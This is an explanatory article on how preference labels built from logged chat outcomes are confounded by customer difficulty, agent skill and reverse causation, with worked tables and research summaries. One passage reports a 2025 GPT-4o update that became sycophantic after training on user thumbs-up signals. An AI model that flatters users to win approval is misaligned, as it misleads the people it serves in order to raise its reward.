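# Confounding in preference labels inferred from logged conversation outcomes

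## How conversation outcomes become preference labels

A preference label records which of two texts is better, or how good a single text is on some scale. Developers use these labels to train large language models. They usually pay people to pick the better of two replies to the same message, which is slow and expensive. A company that serves customers by chat already has what looks like a free substitute. Its logs contain years of conversations, each with some record of how it ended, such as whether the problem went away, whether the customer bought something, or what rating the customer left.

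An outcome-derived label is made from the logged record of how a conversation ended (its outcome), without anyone judging the text itself. Such labels favor wording that is common in conversations that ended well, even when it is common there for reasons unrelated to its effect on the customer. For example, an agent (the human worker or AI model who replies) may write a more cheerful greeting when the problem looks simple, and simple problems tend to end in success whatever the greeting. The problem's simplicity is then a confounder, meaning that it affects both what the agent says and how the conversation ends. It creates a statistical link between greeting and success even if the greeting has no effect.

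A model trained on such labels will learn to use the greeting, which is mostly harmless. The same error can also teach a model to avoid a useful sentence. If agents save that sentence for their worst cases, the log will associate it with bad outcomes, and the model will learn not to use it.

### From log to trained model

The company first chooses an outcome and converts it into a label. It can give each conversation a score, either 1 for a resolved chat and 0 for an unresolved one, or the customer's own rating. Or it can compare two conversations and mark the one with the better outcome as preferred. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to score replies based on these labels, and uses those scores to train the model that will talk to customers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in this last stage, developers give the language model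 a prompt, rate its responses, and adjust it so that higher-rated responses become more likely.

Any firm that has kept its old text and results can create both kinds of label. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) considers firms that cannot easily run experiments, and gives the example of a rental platform that wants a model to write listing titles. Past listings with "affordable" in the title may have drawn more bookings, but cheap listings draw more bookings regardless of title. A model trained on that history could put "affordable" in the title of a luxury riverside property.

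Paid annotators compare two replies to the same message, but a log normally holds only one reply and one outcome per situation. To build a preference pair from a log, the company therefore has to compare conversations with two different customers, and the label reflects the differences between those customers as well as the difference in wording.

Customer support is a well-documented early case. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied an AI assistant that a Fortune 500 software company gave to its human chat agents, mostly between the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. The company sells business software to small and medium-sized firms in the United States. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions in chats that averaged 40 minutes, and they spent much of that time diagnosing the problem. Managers already tracked three metrics: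 average handling time, the share of chats an agent resolved, and net promoter score (the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not).

A separate AI firm built the assistant by fine-tuning a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower body of text, in this case a large set of customer-agent conversations labeled with outcomes such as successful resolution and handling time. The AI firm also flagged conversations handled by agents whom the software company considered top performers. Because the flag depends on who the agent is, all of a top performer's habitual phrases count as good material, whether or not they contribute to the agent's results.

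Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the system's purpose as finding conversational patterns that predict efficient resolution. A pattern can predict efficient resolution without causing it. In one of their illustrations, a customer explains a problem and the assistant offers the agent two openings. One is "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and the other assures the customer that the agent can help. The assistant had learned from its training data that such wording is associated with good outcomes. A warm, confident opening may well keep a customer patient through a long diagnosis, but an agent may also be more likely to write "fixed asap" after reading a complaint that looks quick to fix, and the labels don't distinguish between these explanations.

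As well as training the assistant on outcomes, the AI firm trained it further to favour empathy, suitable technical documentation and professional language, in a process similar in spirit to the use of human rankings. Agents saw the suggestions before customers did and could edit or ignore them, and the assistant made no suggestions where it had too little training data. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. That is the effect of the whole tool, including its links to internal documentation, so it does not show whether any particular greeting helped.

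### Training on user conversations in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the 2020 assistant, which advised people, its successors often reply to customers directly, and their developers train them on far more conversations. Intercom, a customer-service software company, runs an AI agent named Fin. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reports that Fin was resolving almost two million customer issues a week in March 2026, and that the company had just moved nearly all of its English-language chat and email conversations to Apex 1.0, a model it had trained itself. VentureBeat reported that the training used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward scores) grounded in real resolution outcomes. According to Fin's page about the successor model, Apex 2.0, Fin's models learn from de-identified past interactions, and the new version achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first. One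 of the supporting models sorts customers' messages into positive feedback, negative feedback or no feedback, and detects when a conversation has ended.

General-purpose chatbots rarely have a resolution flag, so their developers infer the outcome from what users do next. (The word "customer" covers these users too.) *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply to leave a heart, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The researchers assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply received a heart or 0 if it didn't. They oversampled replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the set. They then trained a reward model on the set to estimate the probability that a reply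 will receive a heart, and used that estimate alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which were both based on annotators' judgments.

They then ran a live A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of three versions of the trained model. The version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the version with a smaller weight received 9.7% more. Because assignment was random, the training caused the increase. But the test measures the combined effect of everything the reward changed, so a reward that credits some phrases correctly and others wrongly could still produce the increase.

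OpenAI similarly added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in its April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, but began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The company named the new signal as one of several changes that may have contributed.

The interval between conversation and training has also shrunk. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, deploys a version of its Composer model, converts users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model and runs it through a set of tests. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

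When users leave no hearts or clicks, their follow-up message can serve as the outcome. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, about 82% of the follow-ups carried no explicit feedback on the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% positive. The researchers had a language model sort follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, then dropped the neutral level and scored the other four from 1 to 4. This produced about 186,000 scored replies, which they used to train a reward model without preference pairs. On standard tests it performed about as well as reward models trained on preference pairs, and on some tests better.

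Labels inferred from user reactions still involve considerable judgment, as two of Peng and colleagues' corrections show. They relabeled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a reply on a similar subject within two turns. A reply can therefore score well because of the mood of the conversation around it. They also corrected 572 cases in which users had reacted badly to a proper refusal. With this second correction, the smaller of their two reward models picked the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases that called for one, compared with 28.5% without it.

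A different approach makes pairs within a single conversation. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, named their method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They classified the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.51% were renewed attempts with feedback, in which the user clarifies the request or says what was wrong with the answer. Open praise made up 1.25%. The method has two variants:

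- In *user-guided rewrites*, a model revises the unsatisfactory reply in light of the user's feedback. The rewrite becomes the preferred text of the pair and the original the rejected one.
- In *user-based rewards*, a model writes 64 candidate replies to a request. An existing reward model scores them against a short description of the user's tastes, which a language model has drawn up from that user's past conversations. The highest and lowest scorers form the pair.

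Both variants train the model on these pairs by direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model to favour the preferred text and needs no separate reward model for training. In a study with ten human judges, the two trained models won 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons with the original model. The first variant gained 23.4 points on the researchers' user-based evaluation when a reward model filtered out poor rewrites, but only 2.5 points without the filter.

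This design avoids a source of confounding that affects pairs drawn from two different chats. Both texts answer the same user at the same point in the same conversation, so an easy-to-please user can't make one look better than the other. But no user ever received the rewrite, so nobody knows how the conversation would have ended if one had. The design assumes the rewrite is better, and the filter checks this with another model's judgment. To avoid training on the output of OpenAI's models, Jin and colleagues also kept only the users' messages and had Meta's Llama model regenerate the chatbot's replies, so the rejected text is not the reply the user complained about in the log. Their data were also fixed in advance. They name a continuously updated model that learns from its own conversations as a goal for later work, and Cursor's five-hour cycle comes close to this.

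### The outcome that nobody observed

Each of these labels stands in for whether a conversation would have ended better if the agent had said a particular thing. Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. For a single phrase and a single chat, let T be 1 if the agent says the phrase and 0 if not. Let Y(1) be the chat's outcome if the agent says the phrase, with 1 for resolved and 0 for unresolved, and let Y(0) be the same chat's outcome if the agent leaves the phrase out. The effect of the phrase in that chat is Y(1) − Y(0). The log contains only one of these two outcomes, because the agent either said the phrase or did not. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this framework to preference labels and points out that this is the problem called generalisation in machine learning, since a reward model has to predict how people would react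 to texts they never saw.

Averages over many chats are easier to estimate than single effects, but two different averages are easy to confuse. Anyone can compute E[Y | T = 1], the average outcome of the chats in which agents said the phrase, from the log. A company that trains a model to use the phrase needs E[Y(1)], the average outcome if agents said the phrase in every chat.

A hypothetical support desk shows how much the observed difference in outcomes can differ from the causal effect. The desk handles 1,000 chats, 600 easy and 400 hard. Agents resolve 90% of the easy chats and 40% of the hard ones. They use a certain phrase in 80% of easy chats and 25% of hard chats. The phrase has no effect on the outcome, so Y(1) = Y(0) in every chat.

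| | Chats with the phrase | Of these, resolved | Chats without it | Of these, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (600) | 480 | 432 (90%) | 120 | 108 (90%) |
| Hard (400) | 100 | 40 (40%) | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| All (1,000) | 580 | 472 (81.4%) | 420 | 228 (54.3%) |

The phrase makes no difference within each of the other rows. It appears to add 27 percentage points in the bottom row because 83% of chats with the phrase are easy, compared with 29% of those without it. If the company ordered its agents to say the phrase in every chat, they would still resolve 700 of 1,000, not the 814 you would predict from the bottom row.

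The labels contain the same error. If each label is a score, chats with the phrase average 0.81 and chats without it average 0.54. If the labels are preferences between pairs, suppose the company randomly matches resolved chats with unresolved ones and marks the resolved chat as preferred. Among pairs in which exactly one chat contains the phrase, that chat is preferred 79% of the time. If the company had matched easy chats only with easy ones and hard chats only with hard ones, the figure would be 50%.

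A little algebra separates the gap into its parts:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0] )

The first term on the right is the average effect of the phrase in the chats where agents said it. The bracket is the difference there would be between the two groups of chats if nobody had said the phrase. At the support desk, the first term is zero and the bracket is the full 27 points. From a real log, the company can calculate only the left-hand side.

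Even a million more chats would make the resolution rates more precise without showing whether the phrase caused the difference between them. At another desk, all customers could be equally difficult and the phrase could really raise resolution from 54.3% to 81.4%. If the log doesn't record difficulty, it would look the same at both desks, with 472 of 580 chats resolved in one group and 228 of 420 in the other, so the company could not tell which desk it runs. Identification means showing that a causal quantity such as E[Y(1)] can be computed from the available data, and it always requires assumptions from outside the data.

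### Causal graphs and three assumptions

A causal graph shows some of these assumptions. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. The graph for the support desk has an arrow from difficulty to phrase, since agents choose their words after seeing the problem, and another from difficulty to resolution. There is no arrow from phrase to resolution. The two are still correlated because a path connects them through difficulty. Comparing only chats of equal difficulty blocks that path.

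The graph also helps check whether a company's practices remove confounding. The software company in *Generative AI at Work* assigned chats within the group of agents under study to whoever was available, with no further screening. This removes the arrow from the customer's problem to the agent who receives it, but the arrow from the problem to the words the agent then picks remains.

Recovering E[Y(1)] from a log depends on three assumptions, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar restate for preference data. The versions below are for one phrase and its outcome, and X stands for whatever the log records about the circumstances of a chat.

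**Consistency** means that the logged outcome is Y(1) if the agent said the phrase and Y(0) if the agent did not. This requires "saying the phrase" to be the same treatment in every chat. A cheerful greeting within five seconds may have a different effect from the same greeting after a ten-minute wait, in which case Y(1) has no single value. Consistency also requires that what an agent types in one chat does not affect other chats, which is doubtful where agents handle several at once, as they could at the software company. The assumption is also doubtful for the rewritten WildChat replies in Jin and colleagues' data, because the logged reaction was to a different text from the one that receives the label.

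**No unmeasured confounding** means that among chats with the same X, whether the agent said the phrase is independent of Y(1) and Y(0). At the support desk, this holds if and only if X includes difficulty. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example with chatbots, where the person who judges a reply usually also wrote the prompt. Medical experts ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon, and like such replies. Unless the data record who is an expert, the labels will make it look as if people in general enjoy jargon. Assigning prompts at random would stop expertise from affecting which replies a person sees, though experts and lay people would still differ in taste. Researchers cannot confirm this assumption from a log, because every chat is missing one of the two potential outcomes.

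**Overlap** means that for every X that occurs, the probability that the agent says the phrase, called the propensity, is strictly between 0 and 1. The support desk has propensities of 0.80 and 0.25, so every cell of the table contains some chats. If agents never used the phrase in hard cases, the log would contain no evidence of its effect in those cases, and any estimate of that effect would be a guess based on the easy ones.

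Together the three assumptions turn the unobservable average into one that the company can compute. E[Y(1)] is the average of E[Y(1) | X = x] over all circumstances x, weighted by how common each one is. With no unmeasured confounding, that conditional average is the same among the chats with the phrase as among all chats with the same x. Consistency makes it equal to the average outcome logged for those chats, and overlap guarantees that there are some to average. So

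E[Y(1)] = Σ P(X = x) · E[Y | T = 1, X = x], with the sum over all x.

For the support desk, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 for chats with the phrase. The same sum for chats without the phrase is also 0.70, so the formula correctly estimates the effect as zero.

Overlap is harder to achieve for complete replies than for a single phrase that is either present or absent. Few long messages occur twice word for word, so overlap fails for almost any complete reply. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar address this by assuming that a limited set of underlying features, such as tone, length and correctness, captures everything in a text that affects people's reactions. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of features, and a reward model can estimate the reaction to a new reply from earlier replies with the same features. Ordinary logs can still fail this much weaker requirement.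 For example, questions about work tend to draw formal answers, and if they always did, no amount of data could separate the effect of a formal tone from that of a professional topic.

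## Differences between customers and in who serves them

At the hypothetical support desk, chats differed only in difficulty. Real customers also differ in mood and in what they need, and real agents differ in skill and in which customers they get. A phrase can therefore get credit or blame for an outcome that was due to the customer or the agent.

### What customers bring to a conversation

Some problems are much harder to resolve than others, and agents use different words when handling them. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied about 81,000 conversations at a nonprofit that counsels people in crisis by text message. Afterwards the service asked each texter whether they felt better, the same or worse, and got an answer for 19% of conversations. Among these, texters reported feeling better after 71.1% of conversations about family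 problems and 57.3% of conversations about suicide. Counselors presumably ask about immediate danger mostly when a texter has mentioned suicide, so labels made from these answers would count against that question.

A customer's mood also affects how agents write. *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* used software to score the emotion in customers' messages to an online contact center. Negative emotion made agents reply more slowly, write longer messages and need more messages to finish a request. Complex requests could produce the same pattern without any effect of mood, since they both annoy customers and take longer to handle. The researchers therefore compared messages within the same request, which holds its complexity constant. Slow replies and long exchanges also made customers more negative. Long messages will thus tend to appear in conversations with unhappy customers, and labels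 made from ratings may favor short messages for that reason alone.

*How May I Help You?* (2017) treats such correlations as advice. It covers 800 customer-service conversations on Twitter with four companies. Annotators judged whether each customer was satisfied, whether the customer was frustrated, and whether the agent had resolved the problem. The researchers trained a classifier to predict these judgments from the type of each message (such as an apology, a question or a suggestion) and its position in the conversation. An apology in the first three messages was among the most informative signs of a frustrated customer, while an apology in messages four to six pointed to a satisfied one.

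The researchers proposed using such patterns as guidelines for automated support. But agents have the most reason to open with an apology when a customer is already angry. The annotators judged frustration over the whole conversation, so the label may partly reflect the anger that prompted the apology. An automated agent that followed the pattern would stop apologizing to the customers with the most to complain about.

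Comparing only conversations about the same issue reduces this confounding but doesn't remove it. People with the same issue still differ in ways that few logs record, such as how desperate they are or how willing they are to talk. Althoff and colleagues found that texters who gave only a short description of their situation were less likely to feel better afterwards. A counselor has to ask such a texter more questions, so asking questions would look harmful even among conversations with the same issue label.

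### Phrases as marks of a good agent

Even if all customers were alike, differences between agents could cause confounding. Imagine a second support desk with two groups of agents who handle 500 chats each. Some of them use a certain phrase that has no effect on whether a chat is resolved. Skilled agents resolve 85% of their chats and say the phrase in 80% of them. The other agents resolve 60% and say the phrase in 30%.

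| | Chats with the phrase | Of these, resolved | Chats without it | Of these, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled agents (500) | 400 | 340 (85%) | 100 | 85 (85%) |
| Other agents (500) | 150 | 90 (60%) | 350 | 210 (60%) |
| All (1,000) | 550 | 430 (78.2%) | 450 | 295 (65.6%) |

The phrase appears to raise the resolution rate by 12.6 percentage points. Skilled agents handle 72.7% of the chats with the phrase but 22.2% of those without it, and their resolution rate is 25 points higher than that of other agents. This difference in agents accounts for the whole apparent effect, since 25 × (0.727 − 0.222) = 12.6. In preference pairs made the same way as at the first desk, the chat with the phrase would beat the chat without it 65% of the time.

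Randomly assigning customers would not remove this error, because the example already assumes that both groups get the same mix of customers. The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied gave each chat to whichever agent was free, but its agents differed in ability. The best ones were often better at diagnosing the technical fault, and they asked more questions before offering a solution. Anything else those agents habitually wrote would also appear more often in chats with good outcomes, whether or not it helped.

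The AI firm in that study gave extra weight to top performers' chats. This is defensible, because much of what good agents do, such as choosing the moment for a clarifying question, is hard to measure, and a model that imitates their text may still learn it. But this also gives extra weight to habits that have no effect on whether a chat is resolved. At the second support desk, the phrase appears in 55% of all chats and 59% of resolved ones. If the company trained a model to imitate resolved chats and counted the ones from skilled agents twice, the phrase would appear in 67% of the training examples.

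Many companies also route customers according to agents' skill, which confounds differences between agents with differences between customers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes after-sales support at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where the algorithm that matches customers to agents uses the agents' past performance. Stronger and weaker agents may therefore get different work, even within the same broad issue category.

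Routing by skill can reverse the direction of the error. If the second desk sent its hardest chats to the skilled agents, they might resolve only 55% of their chats while the others resolved 75%. If both groups used the phrase as often as before, it would appear to lower the resolution rate by 10.1 points.

Text from an AI assistant can also indicate who is typing, as it did among the Alibaba agents. In a four-week experiment, the company gave a random half of 5,940 newer agents an assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with lower past ratings and shorter tenure used the drafts more. Agents also used them more in a customer's first contact about a problem, and less when handling many chats at once. The assistant's wording therefore appears disproportionately in weaker agents' chats, which would make it look worse than it is, and in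 first contacts, which may be easier. Comparing chats with and without the drafts would mix these differences with the effect of the text.

Agents who choose their own cases create a similar problem. The counselors in Althoff and colleagues' data picked texters from a queue. From 113 counselors who each had more than 15 rated conversations of at least 30 messages, the researchers compared the language of the 40 most successful with that of the 40 least successful. Success rates ran from 66.3% to 85.5% among the most successful and from 42.1% to 58.6% among the least successful.

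They also checked whether the first group had picked easier texters. Both groups took the topmost request in the queue about 60% of the time, worked similar shifts and dealt with similar issues. The small differences in issues explain very little, since applying the overall success rate for each listed issue to each group's mix gives expected rates less than half a percentage point apart.

These checks make it unlikely that choice of issue produced the gap, but two other explanations remain. Counselors skipped the topmost request about 40% of the time, perhaps for reasons that the issue labels do not capture. Chance also affects which group a counselor is placed in. For a counselor with 16 rated conversations and a true success rate of 63%, the standard error of the observed rate is 12 points.

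### Comparing counselors within a shift

In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) re-examined counselor-level comparisons of this kind at Crisis Text Line, a free service whose volunteers counsel people in crisis by text message. They call an agent's usual way of talking, such as writing long messages, a tendency. They wanted to estimate what they call the allocation effect, which is how much the outcome would change if the platform gave a conversation to a counselor with one tendency instead of a counselor with another.

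Take two counselors, J and K. Let R(j, c) be the average outcome when a counselor with J's tendencies handles a set of conversations c, and let R(k, c) be the same for K's tendencies. J handled the set c₁ and K handled c₂, so the platform can compute R(j, c₁) and R(k, c₂). Zhang and colleagues subtract one from the other, then subtract and add back a term that nobody observed, R(k, c₁):

R(j, c₁) − R(k, c₂) = [ R(j, c₁) − R(k, c₁) ] + [ R(k, c₁) − R(k, c₂) ]

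The first bracket is the allocation effect, since it compares two tendencies on the same conversations. The second is selection bias, which arises because J and K handled different people. For example, J might succeed in 80% of her conversations and K in 70% of his. If a counselor like K would have succeeded in 77% of J's conversations, then 3 points of the 10-point gap are the allocation effect and 7 are selection bias.

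A selection bias of that size is plausible at Crisis Text Line. One of the platform's outcomes is closure, meaning that a conversation ends properly rather than because the texter stops replying. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75% of conversations closed properly, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m. Texters' problems also changed over the day. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations at their morning peak and 22% in the afternoon. A counselor who works nights could therefore have a closure rate several points higher than one who works afternoons without being any better at closing conversations.

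Counselors choose their shifts, but within a shift the platform assigns texters to them at random. Two counselors on the same shift therefore get the same kinds of texters on average, and the second bracket averages zero. Zhang and colleagues defined a shift as a six-hour block on a given day of the week within a three-month period. They compared each pair of counselors only on shifts that both had worked, then averaged the differences, weighting each shift by the number of conversations the less active of the two had taken in it.

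Matching conversations by issue works well only if a researcher measures everything about a texter that affects the outcome, including their state of mind. Comparing within shifts has a big advantage because the researcher only has to know how the platform decides who talks to whom. It is therefore no use where agents pick their own customers for reasons nobody records.

### Measuring behavior and outcome on separate conversations

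Random assignment makes the counselors' conversations comparable on average, but it does not show a counselor's tendencies. Researchers have to infer these from what the counselor wrote, and people adapt their writing to whoever they are talking to.

A cheerful writing style can appear to improve ratings even when all counselors have the same habits. If they all write cheerfully when the texter is cheerful, and cheerful texters leave better ratings, then counselors who happen to get more cheerful texters will show both more cheerful writing and better ratings.

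More data per counselor would not help. As the number of conversations grows, counselors differ less in their average cheerfulness and average ratings, but both differences shrink at the same rate. If the conversations are independent and the counselors identical, the correlation between the two averages equals the correlation across single conversations, however many conversations each average includes.

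Zhang and colleagues address this problem by measuring the behavior in a counselor's even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. If a counselor happens to get unusually cheerful texters in one set, that doesn't make cheerful texters more likely in the other, so only something lasting about the counselor can connect the behavior to the outcomes.

A lasting difference between texters would also connect the two sets. A counselor who always works nights has night-time texters in both, so the split has to be combined with the comparison within shifts. The split also requires that one conversation does not affect another, which is reasonable for a crisis line where few people return but doubtful for an account manager who talks to the same clients every month.

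### What survived at Crisis Text Line

The researchers applied these methods to 4,861 counselors who had taken at least 80 conversations, using the first 80 from each. They were 34% of all counselors but had taken 83% of the platform's conversations. The study used closure, which 72% of conversations reached, and a rating of whether the conversation was helpful. Texters rated 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive.

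The team examined six behaviors that earlier studies had linked to good outcomes: the length of the conversation, the length of the counselor's messages, the speed of the counselor's replies, positive sentiment, similarity in wording to the texter's previous message, and how far counselors adapt their style to the texter's.

The researchers measured the relation between behavior and outcome with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of counselors. It is the share of pairs in which the counselor with more of the behavior also has the better outcomes, minus the share in which that counselor has the worse outcomes. A value of zero means no relation. They calculated tau first with behavior and outcome measured on all of a counselor's conversations, then with the two measured on separate conversations, and finally with the comparison within shifts added.

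The association with conversation length changed the most. In the simple comparison, counselors with longer conversations closed many more of them. But a conversation that the texter abandons is almost bound to be shorter, and abandoned conversations averaged 20.0 messages, compared with 28.4 for closed ones. When the researchers measured length and closure on separate conversations, the association shrank sharply. Within shifts, it was no longer statistically significant.

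The apparent effect of positive sentiment also disappeared. Counselors wrote more positively in conversations that ended well, but giving more conversations to counselors who tend to write positively is not expected to improve ratings or closure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the correlation may have arisen because some texters were easier to help from the start. A company that made labels from the same ratings would still have rewarded positive wording.

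Two counselor tendencies were still associated with better ratings after both corrections: writing longer messages and echoing more of the texter's words. *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* found that customers' bad moods also lengthen agents' messages. So although a habit of writing long messages can be a sign of a good counselor, a long message in a single conversation may reflect the customer's unhappiness.

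To test how well these tendencies predict future results, the researchers measured each counselor's behavior in the first 40 conversations and trained a model to predict which of two counselors on the same shift would do better in the next 40. On counselors left out of training, the model picked the one with better ratings 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For closure, it was right 50.8% of the time.

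A counselor's past ratings predicted their future ratings with only 53.1% accuracy, worse than simple habits of speech did, perhaps because so few texters leave ratings. Past closure predicted future closure with 51.6% accuracy, slightly better than speech habits did.

Small advantages in prediction can still matter across a whole platform. Zhang and colleagues simulated 55 shifts as if the quarter of counselors the model ranked highest had taken every conversation in their shift. In the simulation, the share of positive ratings rose in 74% of the shifts. The same simulation for closure showed no significant improvement. Both simulations assume that counselors could take on the extra conversations without getting tired or doing worse, and the researchers present them only as a check on whether a real experiment would be worthwhile.

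The main estimates also depend on assumptions that Crisis Text Line only approximately meets. The platform prioritizes clear cases of suicidal thoughts, so assignment within a shift is not perfectly random. Experienced counselors can handle several conversations at once, so a difficult one may affect the others. Zhang and colleagues leave open how sensitive their results are to these departures.

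### Allocating agents and teaching phrases

Even if every assumption held, the study would show which counselors should get more conversations, but a company training a model needs to know which phrases to teach. At the second support desk, for example, agents who often say the phrase do resolve more chats, and they would still do so within shifts and on separate conversations. Giving every chat to the skilled group would raise the resolution rate from 72.5% to 85%, if they could handle the extra work. Teaching the phrase to the other group would leave that group's rate at 60%.

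Zhang and colleagues likewise note that the long messages in their data may be a by-product of eloquence, in which case an instruction to write more would achieve nothing. Training a model on a reward model's scores works like such an instruction, because the scores push it toward particular text. The results for echoing and message length are therefore good evidence about counselors but weak evidence about what an AI agent should write.

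The negative results have a similar limit. Counselors with a positive style did no better overall, but a positive sentence could still help in some conversations and hurt in others, and averaging over a counselor's whole style would hide both effects.

A company could instead compare chats in which the same agent did and did not say a phrase. This removes lasting differences in skill, but differences between customers can again confound the comparison, because the agent had some reason to say the phrase in one chat and not in another. Comparing agents with each other averages out the circumstances of individual chats, but it cannot separate the effect of one habit from the effects of an agent's other habits. Zhang and colleagues expect the effect of changing one agent's behavior to be harder to estimate than the allocation effect, and leave it for future work.

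### When users choose the question and judge the answer

A chatbot company may use a single AI model to answer everyone, so its logs contain no skilled colleagues whose phrases could mislead. But users still choose what to ask, and their aims affect both their questions and how they judge the replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate this problem with their example of experts and jargon, and they also tested how much it harms a reward model.

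The study used HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference labels in two parts. One part contains requests for assistance, labeled for which reply is more helpful. The other contains prompts designed to draw out harmful behavior, labeled for which reply is more harmless. Each kind of prompt was labeled for only one aim, so the original labels cannot show how a person concerned with harmlessness would judge replies to an ordinary request. Another research team had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt and aim.

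With both sets of labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control the confounding. They built six training sets of 30,000 examples, in which the prompt matched the user's aim between 50% and 100% of the time. At 50%, aim and prompt are unrelated, and at 100% the aim completely determines the kind of prompt. They then trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the user's aim along with the text:

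- The *base* model feeds the text and the aim into a single network, which produces a score.
- The *multihead* model first converts the text into a set of features without using the aim. Two separate parts, one for each aim, then turn those features into a score.
- The *adversarial* model adds a network that predicts the user's aim from the features. Training penalizes features that make this prediction easy, which discourages the model from relying on the type of prompt.

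The table shows how often each model picked the preferred reply in new examples. The first figure in each cell is for examples where the prompt and aim matched, and the second is for examples where they did not.

| Matching examples in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% / 60.0% | 66.0% / 62.9% | 66.3% / 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% / 56.7% | 67.6% / 58.6% | 67.9% / 61.3% |
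| 90% | 64.2% / 55.9% | 67.9% / 56.3% | 68.4% / 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% / 54.9% | 67.9% / 53.8% | 68.4% / 53.5% |

As confounding increased, all three models became better at the matching examples and worse at the others. Conversations held back from the same log have the same confounding as the training data, so a company that tests its reward model on them can see its test results improve while the model gets worse at judging replies for users with unusual combinations of aim and request.

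The adversarial model reduced the damage as long as some mismatched examples remained. With 90% matching, it was right on 58.9% of mismatched examples, three percentage points more than the base model. With 100% matching, it did slightly worse than the base model. There is no overlap at that point, and changing the network design cannot make up for the missing evidence.

A second experiment shows that a shortage of such evidence does harm well before the evidence runs out. The researchers used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores replies for truthfulness and for following instructions. They labelled preferences with a fixed rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, so they knew exactly what the reward model should learn. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated.

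Accuracy fell only slightly on new pairs like those in training, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. It fell more, from 64.5% to 57.8%, on pairs in which one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs was 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, which is close to the 0.63 found in the full dataset.

Only pairs of this second kind, where each reply is better on one quality, show how much each quality matters. When one reply is better on both, any positive weights give the same answer. If the differences between replies follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of informative pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is half when ρ is 0 but only 14% when ρ is 0.9. The second support desk also has few informative chats. Skilled agents leave out the phrase in 100 chats and the other agents say it in 150, so only a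 quarter of the logged chats depart from the usual pairing of phrase and skill.

The adversarial remedy also depends on knowing each user's aim, which the experiment supplied but real logs seldom contain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their preferences, or inferring their aims from background information such as earlier conversations. But if a company inferred aims from the type of prompt alone, every type would be paired with exactly one aim, as in the 100% row of the table, where the remedy failed.

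## Phrases that follow success instead of causing it

Agents usually write "you're welcome" because a customer has just thanked them, and customers mostly do that when something has gone well. The phrase will therefore be common in conversations with good outcomes, even though saying it more often wouldn't help anyone. Zhang and colleagues use this example to show how conversations differ from one-way acts such as leaving an anonymous gift, where the giver never sees the recipient's reaction. An agent responds to the customer at every turn, so what the agent writes partly reflects how the conversation is already going.

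A phrase can correlate with success because success prompted it, which is reverse causation. Closing words, thanks and a relaxed tone are the most likely cases, because people tend to use them once the hard part is over.

### A phrase said after the fix

The first hypothetical support desk resolved 700 of its 1,000 chats. Suppose its agents write "glad that's sorted" in 90% of the resolved chats. They also write it in 5% of the unresolved chats, because they wrongly think the problem is over.

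| | Chats with the phrase | Of these, resolved | Chats without it | Of these, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (600) | 489 | 486 (99.4%) | 111 | 54 (48.6%) |
| Hard (400) | 156 | 144 (92.3%) | 244 | 16 (6.6%) |
| All (1,000) | 645 | 630 (97.7%) | 355 | 70 (19.7%) |

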